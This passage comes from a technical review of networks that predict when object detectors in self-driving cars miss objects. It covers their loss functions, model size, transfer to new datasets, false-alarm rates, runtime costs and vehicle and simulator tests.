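A predictor that draws boxes has a worse imbalance problem, because missed cars cover so few pixels. Yang and colleagues combine three losses, one for each branch of their network:

L = 2.5 L(region) + 6 L(centre) + 0.5 L(size).

The target for the region branch is the smallest rectangle around all the missed cars, enlarged by 20%. The branch's loss is one minus the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and target regions divided by the sum of their areas. If the target region has 30 cells, the predicted region has 40 and they share 24, the Dice coefficient is 48/70, or 0.69, and the loss is 0.31. Adding empty background to the image doesn't change this value, which makes the loss suitable for small targets.

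The centre branch uses cross-entropy with a focal weight that grows with the error. At the centre of a missed car, a predicted score of s gets a weight of exp(4(1 − s)), which is about 1.5 for a score of 0.9 and 25 for a score of 0.2. On a background cell, the weight is exp(2s), so the loss penalises a confident false centre more than a weak one. The target scores fall off gradually around each centre, so a prediction slightly off the centre is penalised less than one far from it.

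The loss for the size branch is one minus the generalised intersection over union (GIoU). GIoU is the IoU of the predicted and true boxes minus the share of their smallest enclosing box that neither covers. Suppose a missed car's true box is 60 pixels wide and 40 high, and the predicted box has the same centre but is 80 wide and 30 high. The boxes share 1,800 square pixels and together cover 3,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The enclosing box covers 3,200, of which 200, or about 6%, is empty. GIoU is therefore 0.54 and the loss 0.46. Yang and colleagues chose this loss because they grade the final boxes by overlap, which GIoU reflects more directly than separate errors in height and width do.

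During training, Yang and colleagues use the region branch's output to mask the other two branches, so the centre loss counts only cells inside the predicted region. The centre branch then doesn't have to learn from large areas of sky and road. But if the predicted region leaves out a car that the detector missed, the centre branch isn't penalised for failing to predict it. The mask also helps little when one missed car is at the left edge of the image and another at the right, because a single rectangle around both covers most of the street.

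As evidence that the network handles the imbalance, Yang and colleagues report that its predicted boxes cover 2.47% of the pixels, close to the 1.96% that the missed cars cover. They don't report results for a version trained without the region branch, so it's unclear whether the mask is responsible.

### Does a larger predictor help?

The predictors vary widely in size, even though most of them read features from a frozen detector:

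| Predictor | Parts trained on fault labels | Trainable parameters | Frozen networks it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled last map | fully connected layers | depends on layer width | detector |
| Raw or shaped last map | ResNet-18 and fully connected layers | 11.2 million | detector |
| *LFA* | projections, one transformer block, classifier | 1.8 million | detector |
| KGFP | attention layers and two encoders | 2.6 million | detector and DINO |
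| *TRIM* | linear layer and short temporal network | about 0.6 million | laser detector |

The figure for *TRIM* follows from its published layer sizes. The 11.2 million for ResNet-18 is the standard network's parameter count without its final layer. That network takes three colour channels as input. Widening its first layer to accept the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50's last feature map would add about 6.4 million parameters if the filters stayed the same size. In a fully connected classifier, most parameters are usually in the first layer. With 6,144 pooled values as input, a first layer of 256 neurons would have about 1.6 million parameters.

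Yang and colleagues built their image-only predictor from a pre-trained MobileNet, which already responds to general visual patterns, and trained the whole predictor on the missed cars.

There is little evidence that larger predictors are better. The pooled statistics had the best AUROC in half of the 2024 comparisons, and *LFA* beat the last-map predictors and, if those used the ResNet-18, had far fewer parameters. KITTI's training portion has about 136 fault cases, so a ResNet-18 has more than 80,000 parameters for each one, which gives it ample capacity to memorise them. Besides the poor results with longer final vectors, Zimmermann and colleagues report that some versions of KGFP with a deeper encoder for DINO's embedding collapsed during training, producing nearly the same output for every image.

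ConfidNet is a small network that uses an image classifier's features to estimate the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) reports that making ConfidNet deeper did not change its performance.

ConfidNet's training also has a step that the detector-based methods leave out. ConfidNet first learns from the classifier's own features, then gets a separate copy of the classifier's feature layers and continues training on that copy at a low learning rate (*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, 2019). Training a copy lets the features adapt to predicting failures without changing the original classifier's output, but with this method an object detector would have to run a second backbone on every frame.

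### Which settings matter

Yatbaz and colleagues searched the widest range of settings. In 2023, they tried batch sizes of 16, 32, 64 and 128, learning rates of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, and γ values of 0, 2 and 5. They trained for up to 600 epochs (passes through the data) and stopped after 25 epochs without improvement. In 2024, they added a γ of 4.

The best value of γ depended on the dataset. In the 2024 comparisons, 5 was best in 10 of 13 cases on KITTI, while 0 was best in 7 of 13 on BDD100K. Yatbaz and colleagues attribute this to KITTI's imbalance, since a higher γ reduces the dominance of the fault-free frames. This is plausible, but the class weights already correct for the imbalance, and the papers report only the best settings, not how much worse the others were. With so few fault cases on KITTI, some of those settings may have come out best by chance.

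The best batch size followed a similar pattern in 2023. It was 16 for all ten combinations of shaping method and percentile on BDD100K, and 64 or 128 for eight of the ten on KITTI. Rare faults could explain this too, because a training step on a batch without faults only trains the predictor to lower its failure scores. With one fault per ten fault-free frames, about 22% of random batches of 16 contain no faults, compared with 0.2% of batches of 64.

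The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, mattered in some cases. Yatbaz and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent for most predictors but found that Adam worked best for YOLOv8 on BDD100K. For KGFP, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the LARS optimiser was only slightly better than Adam when the final vectors had 64 numbers, but Adam did poorly with 256.

Yang and colleagues found that smaller images made their predictor worse, but raising the resolution from 720 by 300 pixels to 1,200 by 720 brought almost no improvement. They also had to cut the batch size from 16 to 4 to use the larger images, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of higher resolution alone.

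### After the detector is updated

Rahman and colleagues assume that the detector's weights stay frozen during deployment, but manufacturers update their software. The work that follows depends on which part of the detector changed:

| Change | Fault labels | Saved backbone features | Predictor and alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New confidence threshold or suppression setting | make again | keep | retrain and reset |
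| New detection head, same backbone | make again | keep | retrain and reset |
| New backbone weights | make again | compute again | retrain and reset |

When the detector changes, the human annotations remain usable, so making new labels only requires running the detector and comparing its boxes with the true ones. A predictor that reads only the image must be retrained on the new labels but needs no new detector features. KGFP also reads the detector's feature pyramid, so any change to the pyramid means computing its feature maps again. The saved DINO embeddings remain valid because they depend only on the image.

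The predictor's settings may also need adjusting. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that the weaker results for YOLOv8 on BDD100K may come from reusing FCOS's pruning percentiles. Ordinary retraining changes a detector less than replacing it does, so the old settings are a sensible starting point, and the old predictor's weights may be too. None of these papers measures how much accuracy a predictor loses if it stays in use after the detector is retrained.

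If the new detector is trained on the held-out images, they can no longer provide held-out fault labels, and someone has to annotate new images. This mistake is easy to make because the held-out images include known failures of the old detector, which makes them attractive training data. A better detector also gives the predictor fewer failures to learn from. If an update halves the number of faults under a fixed rule, the 136 fault cases in KITTI's predictor-training set become 68, and keeping 136 would take twice as many annotated images.

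## How predictions hold up on new data and at usable alarm rates

A failure predictor in a vehicle has to work on streets that are in neither its own training data nor the detector's, with an alarm threshold fixed in advance. Most results so far come from test images that closely resemble the training images.

### Moving both networks to a new dataset

In 2020, Rahman and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and its failure predictor on one driving dataset and ran both on another, without retraining either. The predictor used the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last feature map. "PR area" is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is average precision computed for alarms instead of boxes:

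| Trained on → tested on | Backbone | Detector's mAP | AUROC | PR area | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → KITTI | ResNet-18 | 0.292 | 0.902 | 0.781 | 59% |
| KITTI → KITTI | ResNet-50 | 0.377 | 0.846 | 0.712 | 66% |
| BDD100K → BDD100K | ResNet-18 | 0.331 | 0.820 | 0.633 | 55% |
| BDD100K → BDD100K | ResNet-50 | 0.499 | 0.795 | 0.595 | 52% |
| KITTI → BDD100K | ResNet-18 | 0.130 | 0.856 | 0.883 | 82% |
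| KITTI → BDD100K | ResNet-50 | 0.182 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 79% |
| BDD100K → KITTI | ResNet-18 | 0.200 | 0.696 | 0.790 | 79% |
| BDD100K → KITTI | ResNet-50 | 0.259 | 0.587 | 0.822 | 81% |

In the last row, AUROC is not far above chance, yet the PR area and the share of failures caught are much higher than when the same networks were tested on BDD100K.

The PR area rises on new data because the detector fails much more often there. A predictor that ranks images at random has a PR area equal to the share of failures, so the area rises with that share even if the predictor learns nothing. For example, the number of confident boxes never predicted failure better than chance, but its PR area rose from about 0.2 on familiar data to between 0.53 and 0.74 on new data. In the setting of the last row, features from the unrelated ImageNet and Places365 networks ranked images slightly worse than chance,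 with AUROCs of 0.483 and 0.493. Their PR areas were 0.818 and 0.821, almost the same as the predictor's 0.822. The detector probably failed on three-quarters or more of the images, and 0.822 is little better than a random ranking would achieve.

The share of failures caught can also rise if unfamiliar images all get higher failure scores, because a fixed threshold then flags more images whether or not the detector fails on them. Suppose the detector fails on 25% of images from familiar streets, and the predictor flags 55% of those failures and 10% of the other images. About 65% of its alarms are right. On new streets, the detector fails on 80% of images, and the predictor flags 81% of the failures and 70% of the other images. The predictor now hardly distinguishes failures from other images, but it catches a larger share of failures and 82% of its alarms are right.

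Rahman and colleagues argue that the predictor becomes more useful on new data because it identifies more of the critical cases. The new data does contain more failures to warn about, but the paper doesn't report the false-alarm rate, which would show whether the warnings were selective.

Predictors did much better when moved from KITTI to BDD100K. Judging by the box count, slightly more than half of those images were failures, so PR areas of 0.883 and 0.833 are well above chance. The AUROCs were even higher than those of predictors trained and tested on BDD100K, but the failures were those of a different detector, so this doesn't show that KITTI is the better training set. KITTI contains only daytime drives, while BDD100K includes night and rain. A detector trained on KITTI probably fails on most night images, which are easy to recognise. Predictors moved from BDD100K to KITTI have no such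 easy group, because KITTI has no night images.

Choices that barely affect a predictor's performance on familiar data can greatly affect it on new data. For KITTI with ResNet-18, the maximum alone gave an AUROC of 0.887, and all three statistics together gave 0.902. On the new data, BDD100K, the same two predictors scored 0.605 and 0.856.

### A less successful transfer

The 2024 tests by Yatbaz and colleagues used the same two datasets, with much poorer results. Across three detectors and both directions, the pooled statistics had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.67. Predictors that read the full last map had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.59 without shaping and between 0.43 and 0.64 with it. Thresholds failed completely in some cases. For FCOS, the predictor using the raw map put nearly every image in one class in each direction, missing 99.9% of the faults in one direction and none in the other.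 Its AUROC was below 0.4 both times.

One reason the pooled statistics did so much worse here than in 2020 may be that the results for the two directions were swapped for some Faster R-CNN predictors. For these predictors, the results labelled as tests on BDD100K include missed-fault rates of 13.08%, 90.65% and 94.39%. These match 14, 97 and 101 out of 107, the number of fault cases that the KITTI-trained Faster R-CNN produced on KITTI's test images.

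The matching count also suggests that the detector was still the one trained on KITTI, and that only the failure predictor came from BDD100K. In that case, the predictor was trained on one detector's channels and tested on another's. Rahman and colleagues kept the detector and predictor paired when they moved them, so each channel kept its meaning. If this reading is right, the 2024 results are more a test of keeping an old failure predictor after retraining the detector, which seems to work badly, than of predicting failures on new streets.

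There is little evidence for the newer camera-based methods. Keser and Knoll report no transfer between datasets for LFA. The AUROC of KGFP, the predictor that uses a foundation model, fell from 0.929 on photographs to an average of 0.803 on six unfamiliar kinds of image.

### Reading several frames instead of one

A pedestrian who disappears behind a van does so over several frames, so a predictor might do better if it can follow the change. *TRIM*, the 2026 monitor for laser-based detection, tests this idea with a small network:

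1. It reads two layers of CenterPoint's backbone, with 128 and 256 channels, and computes five statistics for each channel: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. This gives 1,920 numbers per frame.
2. It scales each layer's numbers to a vector of length 1, so that neither layer dominates.
3. It keeps the numbers for the current frame and the three before it. The annotated frames are half a second apart, so the window covers 1.5 seconds.
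4. A linear layer reduces each frame to 128 numbers, and convolutions along the time axis combine the four frames. They use only present and past frames, as a vehicle would have to.
5. A final layer outputs the probability that the detector has missed an object in the current frame.

Yatbaz and colleagues compared this with a version that had the same features, labels and training settings but used only the current frame. The extra frames raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and lowered the false-alarm rate at 95% recall from 81.8% to 75.9%. The gain in AUROC is small, though larger than the variation between training runs. With 918 fault cases, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.01 if every frame were independent, and the real error is probably larger because neighbouring frames are not. The paired comparison is somewhat more precise, but recomputing the difference on random selections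 of the 150 test scenes would show how uncertain it is.

Most of the benefit came from the first additional frame. In a version that read three layers, AUROC was 0.679 with one frame, 0.694 with two and 0.697 with eight. That version also predicted faults half a second ahead with an AUROC of 0.697, and 2.5 seconds ahead with 0.668. An object that the detector misses now is often still missed half a second later, and Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that such persistent errors may contribute to these scores. Testing only on frames where a new miss begins would show how well the method predicts new failures.

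### How many alarms a vehicle would get

At the published fault rate of 15.25%, 1,000 test frames would include about 153 fault cases and 847 fault-free frames. A predictor that catches 95% of the fault cases, with a false-alarm rate of 75.9%, would raise about 145 correct alarms and 643 false ones. It would therefore flag 79% of all frames, and 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it flagged every frame.

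Accepting a lower recall reduces the number of alarms:

| Faults caught | False-alarm rate | Frames flagged | Alarms that are right | Fault cases among frames passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76% | 79% | 18% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 64% | 68% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% | 22% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 24% | 28% | 27% | 10.6% |

Even when *TRIM* misses half of the faults, it flags 28% of frames, or about 11 of the 40 annotated frames in a 20-second scene. Nearly three-quarters of those alarms are false. At 90% recall, it flags 64% of the frames without faults, and that share would have to fall to about 16% for half of the alarms to be correct.

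If a better detector cut the fault cases to 1 frame in 100, only about 1 alarm in 48 would be right at the recall and false-alarm rate of the 50% setting. Yatbaz and colleagues describe *TRIM* as a signal that takes little compute and should be combined with other evidence, not used alone as an alarm.

Camera-based results look better, partly because their fault cases are more common. On the earlier reconstruction of the KITTI results for Faster R-CNN, *LFA* flags 681 of 1,496 images (46%), and 62% of the alarms are right, though 35% of all the images are fault cases.

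A vehicle could also wait for several suspicious frames before it reacts. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, do this for trackers, which follow one chosen object through a video. For each frame, M is a measure of tracking quality between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest acceptable quality. A running score X starts at 1, and each frame multiplies it by

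1 + λ(ε − M),

where λ controls how strongly a frame counts and depends only on earlier frames. The alarm goes off when X reaches 1/α. If the expected quality never falls below ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α, however long the video lasts.

For example, with ε = 0.5, λ = 1 and α = 0.1, each frame with a quality of 0.2 multiplies X by 1.3, so X passes 10 on the ninth such frame in a row. At 10 frames a second, that takes 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 metres. A miss that lasts half a second would not raise an alarm.

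The guarantee also applies only to M. During normal use there are no true boxes, so M has to come from the tracker's own confidence, which can stay high after the tracker has lost its object. The experiments cover only tracking, but a version for object detectors could use one minus the failure score as M. It would limit alarms while the average failure score is low, but the number of false alarms about missed objects would still depend on how good the failure predictor is.

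### What to do with an alarm

The least disruptive response to an alarm is to reject the image and rely on another source until the next frame. Slowing down is more disruptive, but a vehicle can do it gradually as the failure score rises. A handover or an emergency stop only makes sense if alarms are rare, and they are too frequent at every setting in the table for *TRIM*.

Selective prediction means using the detector only on images that the predictor accepts. It trades coverage, the share of images accepted, for accuracy. Rahman and colleagues call coverage the "declaration rate". In the table, *TRIM* at 95% recall accepts only 21% of frames, but the share of fault cases falls from 15.25% among all frames to 3.6% among accepted ones. At 50% recall it accepts 72% of frames, and 10.6% of those are still fault cases.

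Rahman and colleagues combined both sides of this trade-off in one score, which they call the risk-averse metric. Like the earlier ALERT study, they gave 1 point for a correct output, minus 0.5 for a wrong one, and 0 for declining. The detector earned more points per image with the failure predictor than without it in every test, on both familiar and new data.

The name is misleading because the penalty is mild. If the chance of failure on an image is r, using the detector's output earns (1 − r) − 0.5r points on average, which is above zero when r is less than two-thirds. The best policy under this score is therefore to accept some images on which the detector will probably fail. When more than two-thirds of all images are failures, as they probably were when the ResNet-50 detector moved from BDD100K to KITTI, declining every image scores higher than using the detector alone, so a higher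 score there is not evidence of skill in predicting failures.

Under the same score, whether *TRIM* helps depends heavily on the penalty for a fault. With a penalty of 0.5, CenterPoint would score 0.77 points per frame without *TRIM* and 0.61 with it at 50% recall, because the lost good frames outweigh the avoided faults. The 50% setting raises the score only when the penalty exceeds about 2.7. The 95% setting is the best of the four for penalties between about 13 and 27. Above 27, rejecting every frame scores better still, but then the car doesn't drive. The right penalty for missing a pedestrian is presumably far higher than 27 times the value of one good frame.

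The score is also limited because it treats declining as free of risk and all faults as equally bad. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) measures both the safety a monitor adds and the availability it takes away, and counts an intervention as necessary only if the perception error is hazardous. By that standard, stopping because the detector missed a car on a side street is unnecessary, even if the alarm was correct.

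### Running costs

Yatbaz and colleagues measured the cost of several predictors, in 2024 for camera images and in 2026 for *TRIM*:

| Predictor | Preparing the features | Making the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled last map | 8 ms | 0.04 ms (graphics card) |
| Raw last map | none | 3.0 ms (graphics card) |
| Shaped last map | 75 ms | 3.0 ms (graphics card) |
| Simple measures of the image and the boxes | 204 ms | 0.02 ms (graphics card) |
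| *TRIM*, two layers and four frames | under 1 ms (graphics card) | 0.16 ms (ordinary processor) |

The networks themselves are fast, and preparing their input takes most of the time. Hand-picked measures such as the number of corners in the image take 204 milliseconds, which is too slow for a camera that records 10 frames a second. Using four frames instead of one adds only 0.05 milliseconds, because *TRIM* can store the statistics of earlier frames.

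These figures come from different machines and don't give the total processing time. The times for *TRIM* leave out copying the activations from the detector, and the graphics cards are more powerful than many that a car would carry. The 2024 study also reports 1.1 to 3.2 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. Those times are implausibly long for networks this small and may include start-up time. Keser and Knoll write that *LFA* and the last-map methods all run in under a millisecond, but they give no timings of their own, and their claim conflicts with the 3 milliseconds measured for the ResNet-18 on the full map.

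KGFP is probably the most expensive because of its extra pass through DINO, but Zimmermann and colleagues give no timings.

### When one cause affects both networks

A failure predictor is most valuable if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. But darkness, fog or a dirty lens can weaken both at once. When the detector misses a pedestrian in the dark because the image contains hardly any trace of them, the predictor has the same problem.

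An acceptable average missed-fault rate can hide a much higher rate in some conditions. Suppose that 20% of a car's driving is at night, and that the detector fails on 5% of daytime frames and 30% of night frames. The predictor misses 5% of the daytime faults and 30% of the night faults. Overall, the detector fails on 10% of frames and the predictor misses 20% of those faults. But missed faults make up 0.25% of daytime frames and 9% of night frames, so they are 36 times as common at night.

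There is some evidence that a predictor can fail on the same images as its detector. In one 2024 street scene, Faster R-CNN missed people in badly lit areas, and the predictor that used its feature maps did not flag the frame. This is only one scene, but the transfer results are consistent with the same problem, because new surroundings weakened many of the predictors as well as the detectors.

Bad conditions can also help a failure predictor when they affect the whole image and similar conditions appear in its training data. Darkness over a whole image, for example, is easy to recognise, so a predictor can learn it as a sign of failure. The frames that Rahman and colleagues show as correctly flagged include night, rain and clutter, and their predictors transferred well from KITTI to the more varied BDD100K. The risk is probably greatest when the cause is local, such as one dark doorway in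 a bright street, or absent from the training data.

None of these comparisons gives missed-fault rates separately for day and night or for different weather conditions. BDD100K labels each image with time of day and weather, so calculating these rates would need no new annotation.

Errors can also be correlated over time. If a predictor catches half of the faults in single frames, four independent attempts would catch 94%. But four consecutive frames of the same half-hidden cyclist look similar, and a predictor that misses the first will often miss the rest. This may partly explain why extra frames helped *TRIM* so little.

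### Tests in vehicles and simulators

There appears to be no published road trial or closed-loop driving test from 2025 or 2026 of a predictor trained on an object detector's failures. In a closed-loop test, the alarm changes how the vehicle drives, so the test can measure collisions and needless stops. The 2016 drone flights were a similar test, but their predictor monitored depth estimation rather than object detection.

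*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest vehicle test, in which a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and laser scanners drove in a car park with two monitors, neither trained on detector failures. One monitor compares the objects detected by a camera-based model and a laser-based model. It triggered an emergency stop when the car approached a box with a poster of a car on it, because the camera model detected a truck and the laser model detected no vehicle. The other monitor looks for anomalies in the camera image. It flagged a person lying on the road, and the car stopped. After the team retrained the perception model with the recorded scene, the model recognised the person and the alarm no longer went off.

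These tests show, in two staged scenes, that an alarm can stop a real car in time. Aslam and colleagues call the evaluation qualitative and give no false-alarm rate. They had not yet tested the planned switch to a simpler perception system that groups laser points by shape, and they plan tests on public roads.

*Dual Stress* (2026) tested a different kind of monitor, one for navigation, in simulation. The monitor raised an alarm in 85 scenarios that ended in a collision. In reruns of these scenarios, full braking from the moment of the alarm prevented 82 of the collisions. This is a strong result, but the monitor reads the measured positions and speeds of obstacles, and a detector can't supply these for a pedestrian it has missed. The experiment also had no control runs with the same braking at times without an alarm, so it's unclear how much the timing mattered.

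Even a correct alarm may not prevent a failure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines 30 simulated drives that failed despite a monitor. In all 30, the fallback controller took over but couldn't recover, often because traffic was dense or the situation had already deteriorated too far. A failure predictor for object detection would have the same limit, since its alarm doesn't show where the missed object is.

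*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares perception systems in the CARLA driving simulator on 155 routes, each with three versions of the traffic. It counts how often the car fails to brake when it should and how often it brakes hard without need. The same setup could test whether a failure predictor's alarms prevent collisions and how many needless stops they cause. The test would add the predictor to one of the systems and compare the result with a version of that system that brakes equally often at random.
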